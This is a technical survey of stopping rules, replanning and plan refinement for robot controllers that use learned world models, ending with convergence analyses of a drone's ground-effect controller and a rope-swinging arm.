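Each success rate comes from three to five sets of 50 episodes, so differences of two or three percentage points could be due to chance. On TwoRoom, PushT and Reacher, the rule cut the number of iterations by 6 to 27 per cent with little or no drop in success rate. The simpler variant cut far more, which suggests that the main rule stops later than necessary on these tasks.

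Rules based on the search distribution instead of the cost were less dependable. One, which ends refinement when the spread of the candidates stops shrinking, lowered success on PushT to 77.3 per cent. Another compares each set of elites with the previous set and was very sensitive to its threshold. At 0.8 it never stopped before the limit, and at 1.2 it stopped at the three-iteration minimum.

The cost-stall rule also worked with TD-MPC2, a planner that scores actions by a learned estimate of future reward instead of the distance to a goal image. Over 19 simulated control tasks, with a threshold of 0.003, the rule kept 98.9 per cent of the return of the best fixed depth at a mean depth of 3.8. The worst result was 96.1 per cent, on a walking humanoid. On eight of the tasks the mean depth was 3.0, the minimum needed for two small changes in a row. A fixed depth of three would have done about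 as well on those tasks, so these results are stronger evidence that TD-MPC2 needs little refinement than that the rule can find the right amount.

### Tasks where success falls

On Wall, the rule ran for a mean of 29.04 iterations and solved 36.4 per cent of the problems. That is almost the same as running all 30 iterations, and the success rate is about 21 percentage points below its peak at iteration 11.

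The size of the fall in predicted cost explains why. Tian and colleagues found that a full search lowers the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200 on Wall, Cube and TwoRoom. Even a 30-fold fall over 29 steps averages 11 per cent per step, far above the 1 per cent threshold. A higher threshold would stop the search sooner, but an engineer would need to know where success peaks to choose it. Going back to the plan with the lowest predicted cost would not help either. In all 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems where Tian and colleagues could compare a working plan with the failing plan that replaced it, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

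On PushT, where success with the same model levels off, the rule stopped at a mean depth of 26.4 and success stayed at 85.2 per cent.

### Disagreement among predictions

A planner can also use the model to predict the outcome of the same plan several times. Zhang and colleagues did this with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and measured the spread of the predicted end states. The spread should grow if the search moves towards plans poorly covered by the model's training data, so they added a guard that stops the search when the spread for the elite plans exceeds a set multiple of its lowest value so far.

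On Cube, ten fixed iterations gave 71.3 per cent success in this experiment, and the unguarded rule gave 67.0 per cent. The tightest guard, at 1.15 times the minimum, cut the mean depth from 28.3 to 18.1 and gave 68.7 per cent success. Looser guards, at 1.3 and 1.5, gave 64.0 and 66.7 per cent. With 150 episodes per setting, none of these guards clearly improved on the rule alone. On PushT, the guard at 1.3 stopped searches at a mean depth of 12.1, and success fell to 69.3 per cent, compared with 92 to 98 per cent without it.

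Disagreement between predictions is a weak signal partly because it cannot reveal an error they all share. Randomised versions of one network learn from the same recordings, so a systematic fault in those recordings, such as the wrong positions in the Wall data, can affect them all in the same way.

Averaging the predictions helped more than using their disagreement to decide when to stop. On Wall, the planner that scored each candidate with five randomised predictions beat the cost-stall rule in four of five sets of starts. Averaging changes which plans the search prefers rather than when it stops. It needs five times as many predictions per iteration, and its success rate stayed below the peak reached with a single prediction.

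Zhang and colleagues also added disagreement to the score itself, testing each setting on 100 sets of 50 episodes. Rewarding disagreement, which encourages exploration when a model is still learning, was harmful with a fixed model. A moderate reward cut success on PushT from 86.2 to 31.6 per cent. Penalising disagreement raised success by at most 3.3 percentage points, on Reacher, and the same penalty lowered it by 13.4 points on TwoRoom.

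### Why the cost trace alone cannot be enough

Could a cleverer rule find the right stopping point from the predicted costs? Zhang and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee it. Imagine two tasks, A and B, in which the predicted cost falls in exactly the same way, iteration by iteration. Their real success rates differ:

| Search stops at iteration | Success on A | Success on B |
|---|---|---|
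| 3 to 9 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 to 19 | 60% | 30% |
| 20 to 30 | 40% | 60% |

1. A deterministic rule that reads only the cost trace always gives the same answer for the same trace.
2. The traces of A and B are identical, so the rule stops at the same iteration on both.
3. If it stops before iteration 20, it gets 30 per cent on B, where 60 was possible.
4. If it stops at iteration 20 or later, it gets 40 per cent on A, where 60 was possible.
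5. Whatever the rule, it therefore loses at least 20 percentage points on one of the two tasks.

Choosing the stopping iteration at random reduces the worst-case average loss but doesn't eliminate it. A rule that stops at iteration 10 with probability 0.4 and at iteration 20 with probability 0.6 loses an average of 12 points on each task, and no other probabilities give a smaller worst case.

The proof assumes that the two traces are exactly equal, but Zhang and colleagues did not find such a pair in their experiments. It also assumes one stopping depth for a whole episode, whereas their controller chooses a new one each time it replans. In both constructed tasks, success rises to a peak or plateau and never rises again after falling. The result concerns the worst case, and the choice of stopping depth does not affect success on a task where success is the same at every depth.

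The proof rules out a guarantee based on the trace alone, however a rule processes it. It does not show that every cost-based rule must fail on Wall, because Wall's trace might differ from PushT's in a way that a better rule could recognise. The proof does not cover rules that also use disagreement, a sensor reading or past results on the same task.

### Changing a single planning decision

The success curves for Wall compare searches of different depths from the same start. When an agent replans, every search in an episode can change, so it is hard to tell which decision caused a failure. Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, varied only one search per episode on the PushT task, where a small trained network refined the plan using the gradient of the predicted cost. For eight scenes and two related world models, Chen replayed the same ten opening commands,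 then gave the next search 4, 8 or 12 updates and every later search 8.

The numbers of successes were 9, 8 and 7 out of 16. Extra updates rescued no failing run, so even someone who knew all the outcomes in advance could not have beaten a constant four updates. But every change occurred in a single scene:

| World model | 4 updates | 8 updates | 12 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | cost 19.68, success | cost 10.29, failure | cost 10.29, failure |
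| Related model | cost 21.69, success | cost 21.69, success | cost 7.55, failure |

The costs are those predicted for the plans that the search selected. With both models, a plan with about half the predicted cost or less led to failure. PushT requires both the pusher and the block to end near their goal positions. In the released model's failed run with 12 updates, the block's angle was within tolerance but the combined position error was not.

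One scene out of eight can't show how often extra updates do harm. The cause is also unclear, as Chen points out. The model may have predicted the contact wrongly, the cost may have given too little weight to the pusher, or the later searches may have handled the new situation badly. The experiment does show that, with the earlier history held fixed, extra updates on one decision can lower the predicted cost and turn a success into a failure.

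### Choosing a depth from executed results

An engineer can measure outcomes before deployment instead of relying on the cost trace. Tian and colleagues chose a stopping iteration for each task using a separate set of about 50 problems. This gave 56 per cent success on Wall, equal to the best iteration on the test problems, and 68 per cent on Cube. Both results are better than a full search, but they are 20 and 11 percentage points below the round-trip check with all 30 iterations. Early stopping prevents the loss of some good plans, but the search can find more of them if it continues with a better score.

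Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, turn this measurement into a procedure. It runs a small search budget and the full budget from the same starts and goals, and counts the episodes that only one of them solves. It then uses these counts to estimate the probability that the smaller budget loses no more than a set tolerance. If the probability is high enough, the procedure accepts the smaller budget. If the probability is too low, it tries a larger budget, and if the evidence is unclear, it runs more episodes. If no reduced budget passes, it keeps the full one.

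For LeWM, the accepted budget was 13.3 per cent of the full search on Cube and 80 per cent on Reacher. On Cube, success was 74 per cent with the accepted budget and 71 per cent with the full search. On Reacher, it was 82 per cent with both. A budget that suits one task can therefore be far too small for another. The saving also reduced success in some cases, such as from 95 to 89 per cent on PushT with a faster version of the model. Because the procedure compares each budget with the full search, it could also accept a budget that gives poor results on a task like Wall, where the full search itself does poorly.

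### Comparing predictions with what happened

A fixed budget can't respond to a problem that arises during a particular run. To do that, the robot has to compare what the model predicted with what it then observes. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) found that, across 112 simulated manipulation tasks with DINO-WM, the predicted cost of the chosen plans did not separate successes from failures, while the cost of the real outcomes did. In one task, the model predicted that the chosen plan would open a door, at a cost of 0.79. The door opened much less than predicted, and the real cost was 1.67. The model gave a known working solution a worse predicted cost, 1.00.

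The opposite fault occurred in a failed PushT episode. The model correctly predicted that the chosen plan would fail, but the search had never sampled a plan as good as the known solution, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

Researchers first checked plans against new measurements to save computation, because replanning after every action is wasteful when events match the predictions. In *Acting upon Imagination*, Remonda, Veas and Luzhnica (2021) tested ways to decide when a controller can keep following its old plan. The simplest measures the prediction error after the latest action and replans if the error is larger than usual for the first step of a new plan. Another checks whether the new state lies within the model's predicted range of likely states. Two others run the remaining actions through the model again from the newly measured state and compare the new predictions of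 states or rewards with the original ones.

The methods that looked ahead saved the most searches. In a simulated pole-balancing task, the one that compares rewards needed only 9 per cent of the usual searches without a drastic loss in performance. On the half-cheetah, the simulated runner from the previous section, performance stayed good with 80 per cent of the searches but dropped sharply with fewer than 60 per cent. However, both predictions come from the same model, so if it is wrong about a later contact, it can make the same mistake in both, and the comparison will show no change.

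Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AdaReP*, also take into account how much a small error matters at that moment. After each action, their program measures the deviation d between the predicted and observed states. It also estimates a sensitivity L, the size of the latest change in state divided by the size of the action. The robot replans when d exceeds the tolerance

ε = ε₀ · exp(−a·d) · exp(−b·L)

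or when the old plan runs out. Here ε₀ is the largest tolerance allowed, and a and b set how quickly it shrinks. In practice, the program averages d and L over recent steps before computing the tolerance. With all three settings at 1 and a steady deviation of 0.2, a sensitivity of 0.5 gives a tolerance of 0.50, so the robot continues. A sensitivity of 2 gives 0.11, and the same deviation triggers replanning. This matters when a robot pushes a door near its hinge, where a small movement of the hand turns the door through a large angle.

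Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a physical Franka arm that opened doors and moved a T-shaped block. The method succeeded in 36 of 50 trials, compared with 34 when the arm replanned after every action, and used over 80 per cent fewer model predictions. Fifty trials are too few to show a difference in success, but the reduction in predictions is clear. The arm's model used positions from a motion-capture system. In simulated tasks with camera images, noise and blur made predictions and observations look different even when the motion was right, which caused unnecessary replanning.

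This kind of replanning trigger limits how long the robot follows an outdated plan. It doesn't set the number of iterations for the next search, which uses the same model. If that model wrongly favours oversized actions, the robot may replace one bad plan with another.

The signal also arrives only after the robot has moved, so it can serve as an alarm during the task but cannot approve a plan beforehand. On Wall, the model's position error should show up after the first block of actions. When the model is wrong only about a later collision or grasp, the first block can match its prediction perfectly. The alarm is not always clear, either. Zhang and colleagues tried a detector that compares the predicted final cost with the realised outcome, and its values on Cube overlapped with those on tasks where longer searches did no harm.

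The controller can also use the observations to correct the model. Zhang and colleagues trained LeWM on TwoRoom without any episodes that entered one corner, then set goals in that corner. Success was 37.2 per cent, compared with 87.2 per cent for a model that had lost the same amount of data at random. Updating the model with transitions observed during the test raised success to 56.0 per cent. Updates with shuffled outcomes raised it to only 46.4 per cent, so about half of the gain depended on matching each action with its true result. On Reacher, similar updates reduced the prediction error but, at one stage of training, lowered success by 6.8 percentage points.

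## A trained plan refiner that settled short of the goal

The planners described so far run a new search for every plan. *LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with a network trained in advance to improve plans. The network works with LeWM, the world model of Maes and colleagues, and training it did not change LeWM. An early version failed almost half of its trials on the block-pushing task PushT. It converged short of the goal because its training objective did not match how it was used.

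### One refinement pass

The controller receives the last three camera images and a picture of the goal. Its plan consists of five blocks of five actions, and it stores each block as a list of 256 numbers that it can decode into actions. It drafts a first plan without any predictions, then improves it in three passes. Each pass has six steps:

1. The program decodes the current plan into actions within the allowed range.
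2. The frozen world model predicts the latent state after each of the five blocks.
3. For each block, the program combines the plan's list of numbers with the predicted state, its difference from the goal state, and the size of that difference.
4. One network reads this information for all five blocks, together with the recent images and the goal.
5. A second network uses the result to propose a correction to the whole plan.
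6. The program multiplies the correction by a step size between 0 and 1 and adds it to the plan.

The three passes use the same two networks but have separate learned step sizes of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.31. After the third pass, the agent executes the first block, observes the result and starts again with a new draft. Each decision takes 20 block predictions (four plans of five blocks), compared with 45,000 for CEM at its usual settings. On the same graphics processor, a PushT episode ran 36 times faster than with CEM when both methods replanned after every block.

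The refiner is trained only to reduce the predicted distance to the goal, without examples of correct plans. The program computes this distance, follows its gradient back through the frozen world model, and adjusts the two networks to reduce it.

### How replanning reset the deadline

The early version succeeded in 52 per cent of 50 PushT trials when it replanned after every block, and in 88 per cent when it executed the whole plan first. Replanning normally helps, so Bansal and colleagues suspected a bug. They repeated the test with three random seeds, and the success rate was 42 to 64 per cent with frequent replanning and 86 to 90 per cent without it. A separate test based on the true positions showed the same gap, so errors in the world model did not explain it.

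The refiner settled short of the goal because its training objective mainly scored the predicted distance to the goal after the fifth block, however close the goal was. In the PushT trials, the goal picture came from 25 actions later in a recording, exactly the length of one plan, so an agent that executed the whole first plan usually arrived. An agent that executed only one block before replanning was then about four blocks from the goal, but its new plan was again optimised to arrive after five. Each replan therefore postponed the arrival. Bansal and colleagues call this horizon-reset procrastination.

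Two plans for a goal one block away show why training did not discourage it:

| Plan | Predicted distance after blocks 1 to 5 | Distance after block 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives late | 0.090, 0.053, 0.035, 0.023, 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Arrives at once and stays | 0.015, 0.014, 0.014, 0.015, 0.014 | 0.014 |

These plans score equally if only the final distance to the goal counts. But an agent that replans after each block executes only the first block of each plan, where the late plan is six times as far from the goal. The original objective reduced this problem by also including a term for the distance along the way. Without that term, success with frequent replanning fell to 18 per cent.

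### Where the loop came to rest

Bansal and colleagues measured how the distance to the goal changed from one replan to the next and fitted the update

D(n+1) = c·D(n) + b

where D(n) is the latent distance to the goal after n replans. This is the update from the first section, with its fixed point at b/(1 − c). For the early version, c was 0.579 and b was 0.041, so the loop came to rest at 0.041/0.421 = 0.097. For the corrected version, c was 0.392 and b was 0.024, which gives 0.024/0.608 = 0.039. From a starting distance of 0.491, the two fits give these values:

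| Replans | Early version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.491 | 0.491 |
| 1 | 0.325 | 0.216 |
| 2 | 0.229 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0.174 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.040 |
| 20 | 0.097 | 0.039 |
| 40 | 0.097 | 0.039 |

The standard trial allowed 50 actions, or ten replans. By then the early version had covered almost all the distance it ever would, so longer trials did not raise its success rate, which was 50, 48 and 50 per cent with limits of 50, 100 and 200 actions.

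Both constants contributed to the improvement. A smaller c alone would have moved the resting distance to 0.067, and a smaller b alone to 0.057. With b at zero, even the early version would have reached the goal eventually.

The fit describes a typical trial, but about half of the trials still succeeded. It also measures distance in the model's latent space, while success in PushT requires the block to be within 20 pixels and 20 degrees of its target. Bansal and colleagues inferred from the success rates that the early resting point lies outside this tolerance, but they did not convert latent distance into pixels.

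A check on the size of the changes would have passed this loop, because the distance changed by only about 0.001 between the ninth and tenth replans. Comparing the measured distance with predicted distances reveals the problem more clearly. On separate recorded examples, the early version's finished plans had an average predicted final distance of 0.015, far below the 0.097 at which the loop stalled. A controller could watch for cases where every new plan is predicted to reach the goal but the measured distance stops falling.

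### Training for the right arrival time

The correction uses information that the recordings already contain. Each training example pairs a current image with a goal image from later in the same recording, so the program knows how many blocks, q, lie between them. The new objective scores the predicted distance after block q and adds half the average distance over the remaining blocks:

score = d(q) + 0.5 × average of d(q+1) to d(5)

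For the two plans above, q is 1. The late plan scores 0.090 + 0.5 × 0.031 = 0.106, and the prompt plan scores 0.015 + 0.5 × 0.014 = 0.022, so training now favours the prompt plan. The controller never receives q, so it has to estimate from the images how soon it can arrive.

With this objective, success on the same 50 trials rose from 52 to 94 per cent when the agent replanned after every block, and stayed at 88 per cent when it executed whole plans. Bansal and colleagues also varied the weight of the second term, which rewards staying at the goal, and found no significant difference in success between the settings. They concluded that the improvement came entirely from measuring arrival at block q.

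The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for PushT, 98 per cent. Bansal and colleagues had drawn eleven sets of 50 trials, planning to report the first set on which the controller exceeded 96 per cent both with frequent replanning and with whole plans. No set qualified, so they chose the one with the best pair of results, 98 per cent with frequent replanning and 92 per cent with whole plans. The averages over all eleven sets were 94.5 and 87.5 per cent. The appendix discloses this selection, but someone who read only the abstract would take 98 per cent as the expected result.

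In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) avoided this bias when they evaluated RP1, a similar trained refiner. They chose among saved versions of the controller using four sets of trials and reported results from three other sets. RP1 executes its whole plan before replanning, so its results do not show whether it has the deadline problem. For frequent replanning, they propose a training objective that rewards early arrival, but they did not test it.

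### Planning further than the agent acts

Resetting the deadline is also a problem for CEM, which is not a trained refiner. On the same PushT trials, CEM solved 34 per cent when it replanned after every block and 90 per cent when it executed whole plans. Tests that execute only whole plans, like those of Maes and colleagues, would not reveal the problem.

Vesessook and Yang describe the general fault in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (ICML 2026). If a planner looks H steps ahead but the controller executes only the first K, the planner scores its plans at step H, which the controller never reaches. Scoring the predicted state after step K instead restored performance on PushT and TwoRoom. Summing the distance over all steps helped on a broader set of tasks.

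Neither score was enough when the agent had to move away from the goal to reach a distant door. With the best score based on a single latent cost, the agent solved 26.5 per cent of those problems, compared with 78.8 to 92.7 per cent for methods that gave it intermediate waypoints. Scoring sooner makes a detour look worse because the agent is further from the goal at that point.

Scoring the whole plan does not always make frequent replanning safe. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) averaged the distance over all predicted states. On PushT, with plans twice as long as in training, replanning after every block instead of executing the whole plan reduced success from 83 to 20 per cent with their improved model and from 53 to 18 per cent with the original LeWM. On their own benchmark, where the agent pushes smaller objects,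 frequent replanning instead increased the number of problems the improved model solved from 117 to 147 out of 300.

The amount of search can also distort such comparisons, because a planner that replans more often usually searches more in total. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* reports a PushT test with equal total search, in which a single plan solved 70 of 144 problems and repeated planning solved 52.

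Frequent replanning can work well on a similar task. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten trained models on 64 problems in a short-range version of PushT. The agent solved an average of 33.7 problems when it replanned at every step and 16.8 when it replanned every four steps. Their planner keeps the rest of the old plan among its new candidates, so it can continue an approach it has already begun, but they did not test the planner without this feature. Much of the benefit came from the extra search. With four times as many search rounds per plan, the agent solved 34.2 problems when replanning every four steps.

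The opposite mismatch occurs when the goal lies beyond the end of the plan. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested a planner that looked five steps ahead to control a simulated arm on 16 tasks. To rule out prediction errors, they replaced the learned model with the simulator. Success still fell from 92 per cent with targets five steps away to 41 per cent with targets twenty steps away. The learned model reached 40 per cent at the longer distance, so a more accurate model would hardly have helped. At that distance, good and bad plans can end about equally far from the target, and a necessary detour can score worse than a direct approach that fails. For distant goals, replanning raised success only from 23 to 30 per cent, while nearby subgoals taken from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76 per cent.

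### Running the refiner beyond its trained depth

The second failure concerns the passes within a single decision. Because every pass uses the same networks, an engineer with spare computing time could simply run more of them. The first three passes seem to justify this. These are averages over 256 recorded examples for the version with the original objective:

| Pass | Predicted distance after block 5 | Predicted distance at the goal's own time | Change in the plan |
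|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.058 | 0.202 | – |
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.166 | 0.239 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.154 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.150 | 0.068 |

The change in the plan roughly halves with each pass, as in a contraction with a factor of about 0.5. If that continued, the sixth pass would change the plan by less than 0.01. Bansal and colleagues ran the extra passes and found that the predicted distance improved until pass 5 and worsened from pass 6. The plan never settled and kept changing by about 0.041 per pass.

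The changes to the plan shrank over the three passes, but this was poor evidence that the refiner was a contraction. Part of the shrinkage came from the learned step sizes, which fall by 43 per cent from the first pass to the third. Training also scored only the first draft and the three refined plans, so a fourth pass was never trained to improve the plan or leave it unchanged.

A test validates a controller only for the number of passes used in that test. Raising the number from three to six produces an untested controller, even though the network's weights are unchanged. A program already computes the predicted distance at every pass, so it could guard against this decline by keeping the plan with the lowest predicted distance. As on Wall, this would not guard against model exploitation.

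More passes would not remove the limit shown in the table's third column. Refinement cut the distance after block 5 by almost three quarters, but the distance at the time the goal was due by only a quarter. The passes were improving the quantity that the original objective scored, which was the wrong one for frequent replanning.

Other refiners do not necessarily get worse with extra passes. Sommer and Schilling found that RP1 improved up to eight passes and did not change noticeably after that. Unlike LePlanner, RP1 receives the gradient of the predicted score at every pass, which may help it settle, although no experiment has isolated this effect. In *LeWAM* (2026), a planner refined its plans by gradient steps, and success on PushT levelled off after five updates while planning time kept rising.

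### Unfamiliar actions and an imagined wall

A refiner trained through a world model can learn to exploit the model's errors, just as a search can. Bansal and colleagues therefore added a penalty for unfamiliar actions. They fitted a probability model to the recorded blocks of actions, given the preceding images, and set a likelihood threshold that 95 per cent of real blocks pass. During training, a planned block is penalised only if its likelihood falls below the threshold, so the penalty does not affect the choice among familiar actions.

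The penalty made up about 1 per cent of the training score. In a test with the original objective, removing it raised the share of blocks beyond the threshold from 18.7 to 65.2 per cent, while success barely changed, at 50 per cent compared with 52. The penalty therefore kept most actions familiar but did not improve success on PushT. It acts only during training, so it cannot stop an unfamiliar action when the agent is running. Even with the penalty, the refiner crossed the threshold almost four times as often as the recorded actions did.

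The model can still mispredict the outcomes of familiar actions. Bansal and colleagues trained a separate network to turn latent states back into pictures so they could inspect the predictions. In one TwoRoom episode, the prediction was accurate for the first block. After that, the imagined agent stalled at the wall between the rooms while the real one went through the doorway. Pictures decoded from the real latent states matched the actual scene, so the error came from the world model, not the decoding.

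The episode still counted as a success because the agent was 15.5 pixels from the target, within the 16-pixel tolerance. A successful trial is therefore weak evidence that the model predicted it correctly. On PushT, the prediction error grew gradually over the five blocks, and in both examples the first block was the most accurate. This favours replanning after every block, provided the objective does not lead each new plan to postpone arrival.

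The opposite error is more dangerous because it makes a bad plan look good. Sommer and Schilling found that LeWM predicted successful grasps of a cube when the gripper had missed it. They ran the trained refiner in the simulator, added the resulting episodes to the world model's training data, and retrained both the model and the refiner. Success rose from 92.7 to 95.0 per cent with LeWM and from 85.3 to 93.3 per cent with a second world model. An arm that does nothing scores 56 per cent on this task. Retraining made the false predictions much rarer but did not eliminate model exploitation.

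## A landing drone and a whipped rope: two physical loops and their convergence conditions

LePlanner, the trained refiner, got worse when it ran for more passes than in training, and nothing in its design ruled that out. For some loops, engineers can prove convergence before the robot moves. One example is the control loop of a 2018 drone that calculates its motor command from a predicted aerodynamic force. There is no such proof for a 2022 robot arm that corrects its swing of a rope after each miss, but an older condition from camera-guided robots helps explain why a poor model can be good enough for this kind of correction.

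### A command that changes its own prediction

When a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) flies close to the ground, its airflow interacts with the surface and increases its lift. A controller that ignores this ground effect has trouble bringing the drone all the way down. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the missing force. A pilot flew the drone by hand for about six minutes, mostly between 5 cm and 1.5 m above the ground. The researchers calculated the total force from the drone's acceleration, then subtracted gravity and the expected rotor thrust. The network learned to predict the remainder from the drone's height, velocity, orientation and motor command.

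The motor command is an input to the force prediction because the aerodynamic force depends on how fast the rotors spin. This makes the calculation circular, since the controller uses the predicted force to choose that command. It therefore starts from an old command, predicts the force, calculates a new command and repeats.

Suppose a drone needs 14 N of upward force and each unit of command produces 2 N of thrust. If f(u) is the extra lift that the network predicts at command u, the update is

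u(new) = (14 − f(u)) / 2

Two networks each predict 2.8 N of extra lift at a command of 7. The first network's prediction changes by 0.4 N per unit of command, and the second's changes by 2.4 N.

| Pass | Command, sensitivity 0.4 | Command, sensitivity 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| start | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 5.60 | 5.60 |
| 2 | 5.88 | 7.28 |
| 3 | 5.82 | 5.26 |
| 4 | 5.84 | 7.68 |
| 5 | 5.83 | 4.78 |

Each pass multiplies the distance to the fixed point by half the sensitivity and reverses its sign. This factor is 0.2 for the first network, so the loop converges, and 1.2 for the second, so the swings grow with each pass.

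### The condition for contraction

The real drone has four motors. A control matrix B turns their squared speeds into a total thrust and three turning forces, so the controller uses the inverse, B⁻¹, to convert forces into motor speeds. Shi and colleagues derive the convergence condition by comparing the updates from two commands, u₁ and u₂, while the drone's position, speed and orientation stay fixed.

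1. The desired forces are the same in both updates, so they cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Only the two predicted air forces differ.
2. If L is the network's maximum sensitivity to the command, the predictions differ by at most L times the distance between u₁ and u₂.
3. Multiplying by B⁻¹ stretches that difference by at most σ(B⁻¹), the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any list of numbers.

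The distance between the new commands is therefore at most σ(B⁻¹) · L times the distance between the old ones. If

σ(B⁻¹) · L < 1

the update is a contraction, so the command converges. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because L is the worst case over all commands and the network may be less sensitive near the ones the drone uses.

Engineers cannot easily change B, which depends on the rotors and the frame, but they can limit L during training. A network consists of layers that multiply their input by a matrix of weights. Between layers, this one sets negative numbers to zero, which never increases the distance between two inputs. The whole network's sensitivity is therefore at most the product of the layers' largest stretches. Spectral normalisation rescales each matrix during training to keep that product at a chosen limit γ. For a network with n weight matrices, the rule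 is

new W = W / σ(W) · γ^(1/n)

where W is a layer's weight matrix and σ(W) its largest stretch. Take a network with two layers that stretch by up to 3 and 2, so that its sensitivity could be as high as 6. With σ(B⁻¹) = 0.5, the product could be 3, and convergence is not guaranteed. For a limit of 0.64, the program rescales both layers to a stretch of 0.8. The product is then at most 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32, and each pass removes at least 68 per cent of the remaining distance.

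The same limit applies to the other inputs, such as height and velocity. It prevents the predicted force from jumping when the drone moves slightly, but it also stops the network from reproducing a real force that changes faster than the limit allows.

### A converged command can still be wrong

The condition limits how fast the prediction changes with the command, but not how wrong the prediction is. If the first network above predicted 1 N too much lift at every command, its sensitivity would still be 0.4, so the loop would converge just as fast, but to 5.42 instead of 5.83. At 5.42, the rotors and the ground effect would together provide 13 N, and the drone would sink. A network that always predicts zero would also meet the condition, because its sensitivity is zero, the lowest possible value.

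Shi and colleagues handle accuracy with a separate assumption. They suppose that the model's error never exceeds some bound ε over the states and commands the drone will meet. They then prove that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than

ε / (λ · (K − L·ρ))

where λ and K measure how strongly the controller reacts to errors in position and velocity, and ρ limits how much the command changes between control steps. With illustrative values of 2 for λ and 5 for the term in brackets, a model error of up to 1 N guarantees a final position error of at most 10 cm. Halving the model error halves that distance. But the proof does not supply ε. Shi and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that networks often generalise well to data similar to their training data, which does not cover a gust or a damaged rotor.

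The contraction proof also holds the drone's state fixed, but in flight, the controller makes only one pass per control step, using the command from the previous step, and the drone has moved by the next pass. The stability proof therefore assumes that the command changes little from one step to the next. Shi and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the position controller updates about 10 times a second, while the orientation controller runs more than 100 times a second and the motor-speed controller more than 5,000.

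### What the flights showed

In the landing test, the drone rose to 1 m and came back down. Over ten flights with the learned model and ten without it, the model reduced the final height error from 13 cm to zero and sideways drift by up to 90 per cent. In a harder test, the drone followed an ellipse that passed over the edge of a table, where the ground effect changes abruptly. The height error fell from 15.3 to 2.7 cm. For this test, Shi and colleagues collected new data near the table and trained another network that also took the drone's horizontal position as input. The result therefore does not show that the landing model transfers to new surroundings.

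Simpler corrections were not enough. A model with a single linear layer reduced the height error but could not land the drone, and a constant correction caused large errors at take-off.

The evidence for the sensitivity limit itself is much weaker. Shi and colleagues report that the controller without spectral normalisation could produce unexpected outputs that led to a crash, but they don't give the number of such flights or the value of σ(B⁻¹) · L for either network. The crash could have come from a diverging command or from bad predictions in unfamiliar states, and their plots don't indicate which is more likely. At descent speeds between 1 and 2 m/s, which were absent from the training data, the normalised network's predictions were much smoother than the other network's, but smooth predictions are not necessarily accurate.

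Later drone work used the same method in harder airflow. *Neural-Swarm* (2020) applied the same normalisation to networks that predict the forces between drones flying close together. In *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026), one quadrotor flies directly in the turbulent wake of another. Its controller combines a network with a simplified physical model of the downward airflow, and both were crucial to the improvement. Adding known physics reduces the model error that the network has to correct, a quantity that Shi and colleagues had to assume.

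### Swinging a rope at a target

A drone has to land safely the first time, but a robot arm that misses a target with a rope can try again. Chi, Burchfiel and colleagues (2022), in *Iterative Residual Policy*, used repeated attempts to hit points in the air that the arm could not reach directly. They fixed a 50 cm stick to a UR5 arm and hung a rope from it. Three numbers describe each swing: a maximum joint speed and the final angles of two joints.

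As in other methods that correct an action from one trial to the next, the model, here a trained network, predicts only how changing the action would alter the motion just observed. That motion already reflects air resistance and the rope's stiffness and weight distribution.

1. The arm swings the rope, and a camera records the path of its tip as an image.
2. If the path came within 2 cm of the target, the program stops.
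3. Otherwise it draws 128 random changes to the action. Their spread is proportional to the size of the miss, so the corrections become smaller as the tip gets closer.
4. For each change, the network predicts the new path of the tip.
5. The program applies the change whose predicted path passes closest to the target, and the arm swings again, up to ten times in all.

The training data came entirely from simulation. Chi and colleagues simulated 144 ropes that differed only in length and density. They ran 125,000 actions on each rope, each from three slightly different starts, for a total of 54 million swings.

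The physical ropes differed from these in ways the simulator never varied. Here are the distances from the target, in centimetres, for five of the seven ropes and for two changes to the arm:

| Test | Starting action | After 3 corrections | After 9 corrections | Best action in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference rope | 15.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 21.6 |
| Knotted rope | 8.3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 14.2 |
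| Thick rope | 19.7 | 11.7 | 3.2 | 11.9 |
| Long strip of cloth | 59.6 | 14.0 | 1.9 | 15.8 |
| Bullwhip | 28.7 | 9.0 | 1.9 | 17.0 |
| Stick shortened to 40 cm | 28.4 | 13.3 | 6.1 | 16.0 |
| Stick lengthened to 60 cm | 14.6 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 11.9 |

Averaged over all seven ropes, the error fell from 24 cm to 7.3 cm after three corrections and to 2.6 cm after nine. For the last column, the program measured each rope, searched the simulator for the best action and executed it once. It missed by 15.6 cm on average, even though such a search should hit the target almost perfectly in simulation. Most of the accuracy therefore came from correcting observed swings rather than from having a good simulator. When Chi and colleagues tied four knots in the rope partway through a test, the arm adjusted and the error became low again.

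Some of the remaining error may come from the limits of the measurements. The camera tracked the tip to within about 1.3 cm, and one pixel of the network's image covers about 2.3 cm. The error for the knotted rope stayed at 2.6 cm, slightly more than one pixel, from the third correction to the ninth.

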